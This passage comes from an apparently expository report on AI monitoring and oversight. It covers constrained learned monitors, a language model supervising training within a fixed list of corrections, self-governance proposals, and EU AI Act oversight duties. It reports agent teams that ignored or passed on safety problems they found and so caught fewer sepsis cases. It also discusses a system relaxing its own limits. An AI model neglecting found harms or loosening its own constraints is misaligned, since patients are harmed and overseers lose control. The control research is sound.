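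Some limits on a software agent are easy to specify. If a gate blocks the agent from deleting a database, the database stays as it was, which is safe for most purposes. But there is no comparable check for a false date in the agent's output.

### Learned signals and fixed rules

According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards do not let a verified safety layer use information from a learned component that nobody can verify. This precaution is sensible because an error in the learned component could undermine the safety layer's guarantee. The risk remains even if the component was well calibrated in testing. *GURU* (2026) cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

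Bansal and colleagues relax the separation in two ways. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the main controller the limit that the action violated and requests another proposal. If the new proposal passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The new proposal may let the car steer around an obstacle instead of stopping. The guarantee still holds because the main controller's actions still have to pass the check.

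The safety layer can also use the learned component's lane detection, under formally stated conditions. The simplest case is when the function it uses and the function it supervises do not depend on each other. Lane detection and obstacle detection do not rely on each other, so an error in one cannot spread to the other. But both may use the same sensors, and a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

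A readable rule can make a learned signal easier to manage even when no guarantee is possible. Shakarian describes a system that translates math word problems into equations. It uses rules to manage signs of error and calls a stronger model to correct suspect cases. Only 48.8% of its error flags were right, but the system reached 87.7% accuracy overall. A false alarm does little harm here because it only triggers a call to the stronger model, but the same flags would be much less useful if each one stopped a factory.

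### A fixed list of corrections

An operator can also let a learned monitor diagnose problems itself but restrict how it may respond. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) applies this to a language model that supervises the training of other models. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 reads measurements from the training run, decides whether something is wrong, and either chooses corrections or does nothing. A smaller model puts the decision into a standard format. An ordinary program then rejects the decision if it involves a setting that is not on the permitted list, a value outside the permitted range, or too large a change in one step. The supervising model cannot edit the trained model's weights directly, or change the training code or the definition of success.

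Rao and Advani tested the manager on a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They deliberately chose bad training settings, one set that made the arm reckless and another that made it timid, and ran each condition three times. With the reckless settings, the arm reached the target safely in 12.1% of final tests without the manager and 76.4% with it. With the timid settings, the rate rose from 41.3% to 70.5%. With good settings, it was 69.5%. The manager had the same instructions in both the reckless and timid cases but made different corrections.

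The manager's record of earlier interventions seems to have helped. In a single run without that record, it changed the settings at all 24 opportunities, instead of an average of 14 with it. The safe success rate in that run was 65.6%. The manager kept making corrections before the previous ones had taken effect. The grid-world monitor had a built-in wait of 2,000 moves to deal with the same problem.

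This arrangement is fairly easy to supervise. An operator can shorten the list or narrow a range without retraining anything. The manager also records a predicted effect for each correction, and a program later compares the prediction with the measurements. In the robot experiments, 64 of 86 predictions were fully correct and 21 were partly correct.

Rao and Advani do not present their limits as a formal safety guarantee. Unlike run-time assurance, which restricts the states the whole system can reach, the limits restrict only the changes the manager can make. The checking program would accept a harmful correction within the limits, and small changes can add up. If the manager could halve the collision penalty at each decision, four mistaken decisions would reduce it to a sixteenth of its original value, unless the permitted range stopped it earlier.

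The list also makes the manager brittle, as designed monitors are, because the manager cannot fix a failure whose remedy is not listed. Rao and Advani chose the failures themselves, and they concede that when a failure and its remedy are known in advance, a handwritten controller is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable. They expect a general manager to be more useful when many problems interact, but they have not tested this yet.

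### Should a system govern itself?

Rao and Advani's manager works within limits it did not set. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, give the system a larger role in regulating itself. They argue that a capable system should be able to regulate how it uses its abilities, but that developers treat self-monitoring as an add-on to performance. They call self-governance "bounded" if it operates under specified conditions, and "effective" if those conditions make the system's work more reliable, useful and accountable.

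They ask designers to specify three things together: what the system should monitor and regulate, which procedures will do this, and how people and institutions will use the results. Their most useful point is that a design can fail because these parts do not fit together. For example, a company may document a model's risks without specifying which measurement should trigger an intervention. Or a user may receive an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty but have no time to act on it.

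In the main example, an automated system rejects a person's loan application and calculates that a certain rise in income would change its decision. Before giving this advice, it should check whether the applicant could achieve the increase, whether the increase would really lead to a loan, and how confident it is. It can then present the advice, qualify it, revise it, send it elsewhere or withhold it.

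In their formal account, the system keeps working until its output is good enough for the task within the limits that apply. If y is the output, g the goal and L the limits, it stops at the smallest number of further steps k for which

y after k steps is sufficient for g under L

Something has to judge whether the output is sufficient, and if the same model does this, it may accept its own mistakes, as models did in the experiment with medical images. If its advice rests on the false assumption that the applicant can raise their income, the model will probably also rate that advice as sound.

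Ji and colleagues answer three other objections: that metacognition makes AI sound human, that it is slow and expensive, and that it could expand without limit. They reply to the last objection that a higher level of metacognition can regulate the regulation. This does not solve the problem of shared errors, because the higher level may have the same blind spots. Elsewhere, their account offers a better reply by allowing users, tools and separate checkers to take part in the regulation. But the more the system relies on these outside checks, the less it governs itself.

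Ji and colleagues also want the limits revised in response to feedback from use, but they do not specify who makes the final decision. Revision is reasonable if people approve the changes. If the system can relax a limit because its own assessment favours doing so, the limit does not constrain it when that assessment is wrong.

### Naming a safety lead

An operator can use a team of agents to separate the monitor from the work without building a new kind of component. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiments with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

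One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would then be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The other task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation.

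On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or of the same team on another task, to predict how safe a team will be.

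Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the programmers review one another's work, having the manager or dedicated reviewers do it, and telling reviewers to concentrate on safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. They also tried naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, and having the manager write a document specifying the safety requirements. The table gives the estimated gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

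| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Naming a lead worked well for sepsis but made almost no difference to the news recommender. Combining a lead with a document was the most reliable approach. In both tasks, however, safer programs did worse on the business goal. In a separate test with consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

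The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the whole system, and those who found a problem often ignored it or left it to someone else. Whether anyone tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages do not prove what caused the difference.

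A safety lead resembles an explicit component in that it is an identifiable part of the team, its designers specified its job, and the researchers could compare teams with and without it. An operator can read the safety document and change the lead's instructions without retraining the model. But nobody can read the criteria the lead uses to decide that a program is safe. It also runs on the same weights as the other agents and probably shares many of their blind spots. The role helps when an agent could have found the problem but none took responsibility for looking, and is less likely to help when the model cannot recognise the problem at all. Because the lead acts by editing files, an operator who wants to block an unsafe release still needs a gate.

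### What the law asks of human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. It sets out what the people responsible must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor, but some designs would help with this oversight more than others.

| People must be able to | What could help |
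|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | A designed monitor with readable expectations, and tests of any learned monitor |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Staff training and a suitable interface |
| Interpret its output correctly | Calibrated confidence and readable records |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Controls outside the model, and the authority to use them |
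| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control outside the model, with a tested fallback |

Learned self-monitoring could help people detect anomalies and interpret output if someone has tested it on the system's actual work. It cannot give them the power to override or stop the system, because that power must not depend on the model's agreement. It may also lead people to rely on the system too much, since a precise confidence figure looks trustworthy even when it is wrong. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

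These duties do not yet apply, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

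The requirement to halt in a safe state raises the same design problem as run-time assurance. A stop button that ends the program is enough for an agent drafting a report. If the agent is halfway through moving patient records between two databases, stopping it may leave both incomplete. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether the stop button should finish the current transfer or restore the original database, and then test that procedure at every stage of the move.
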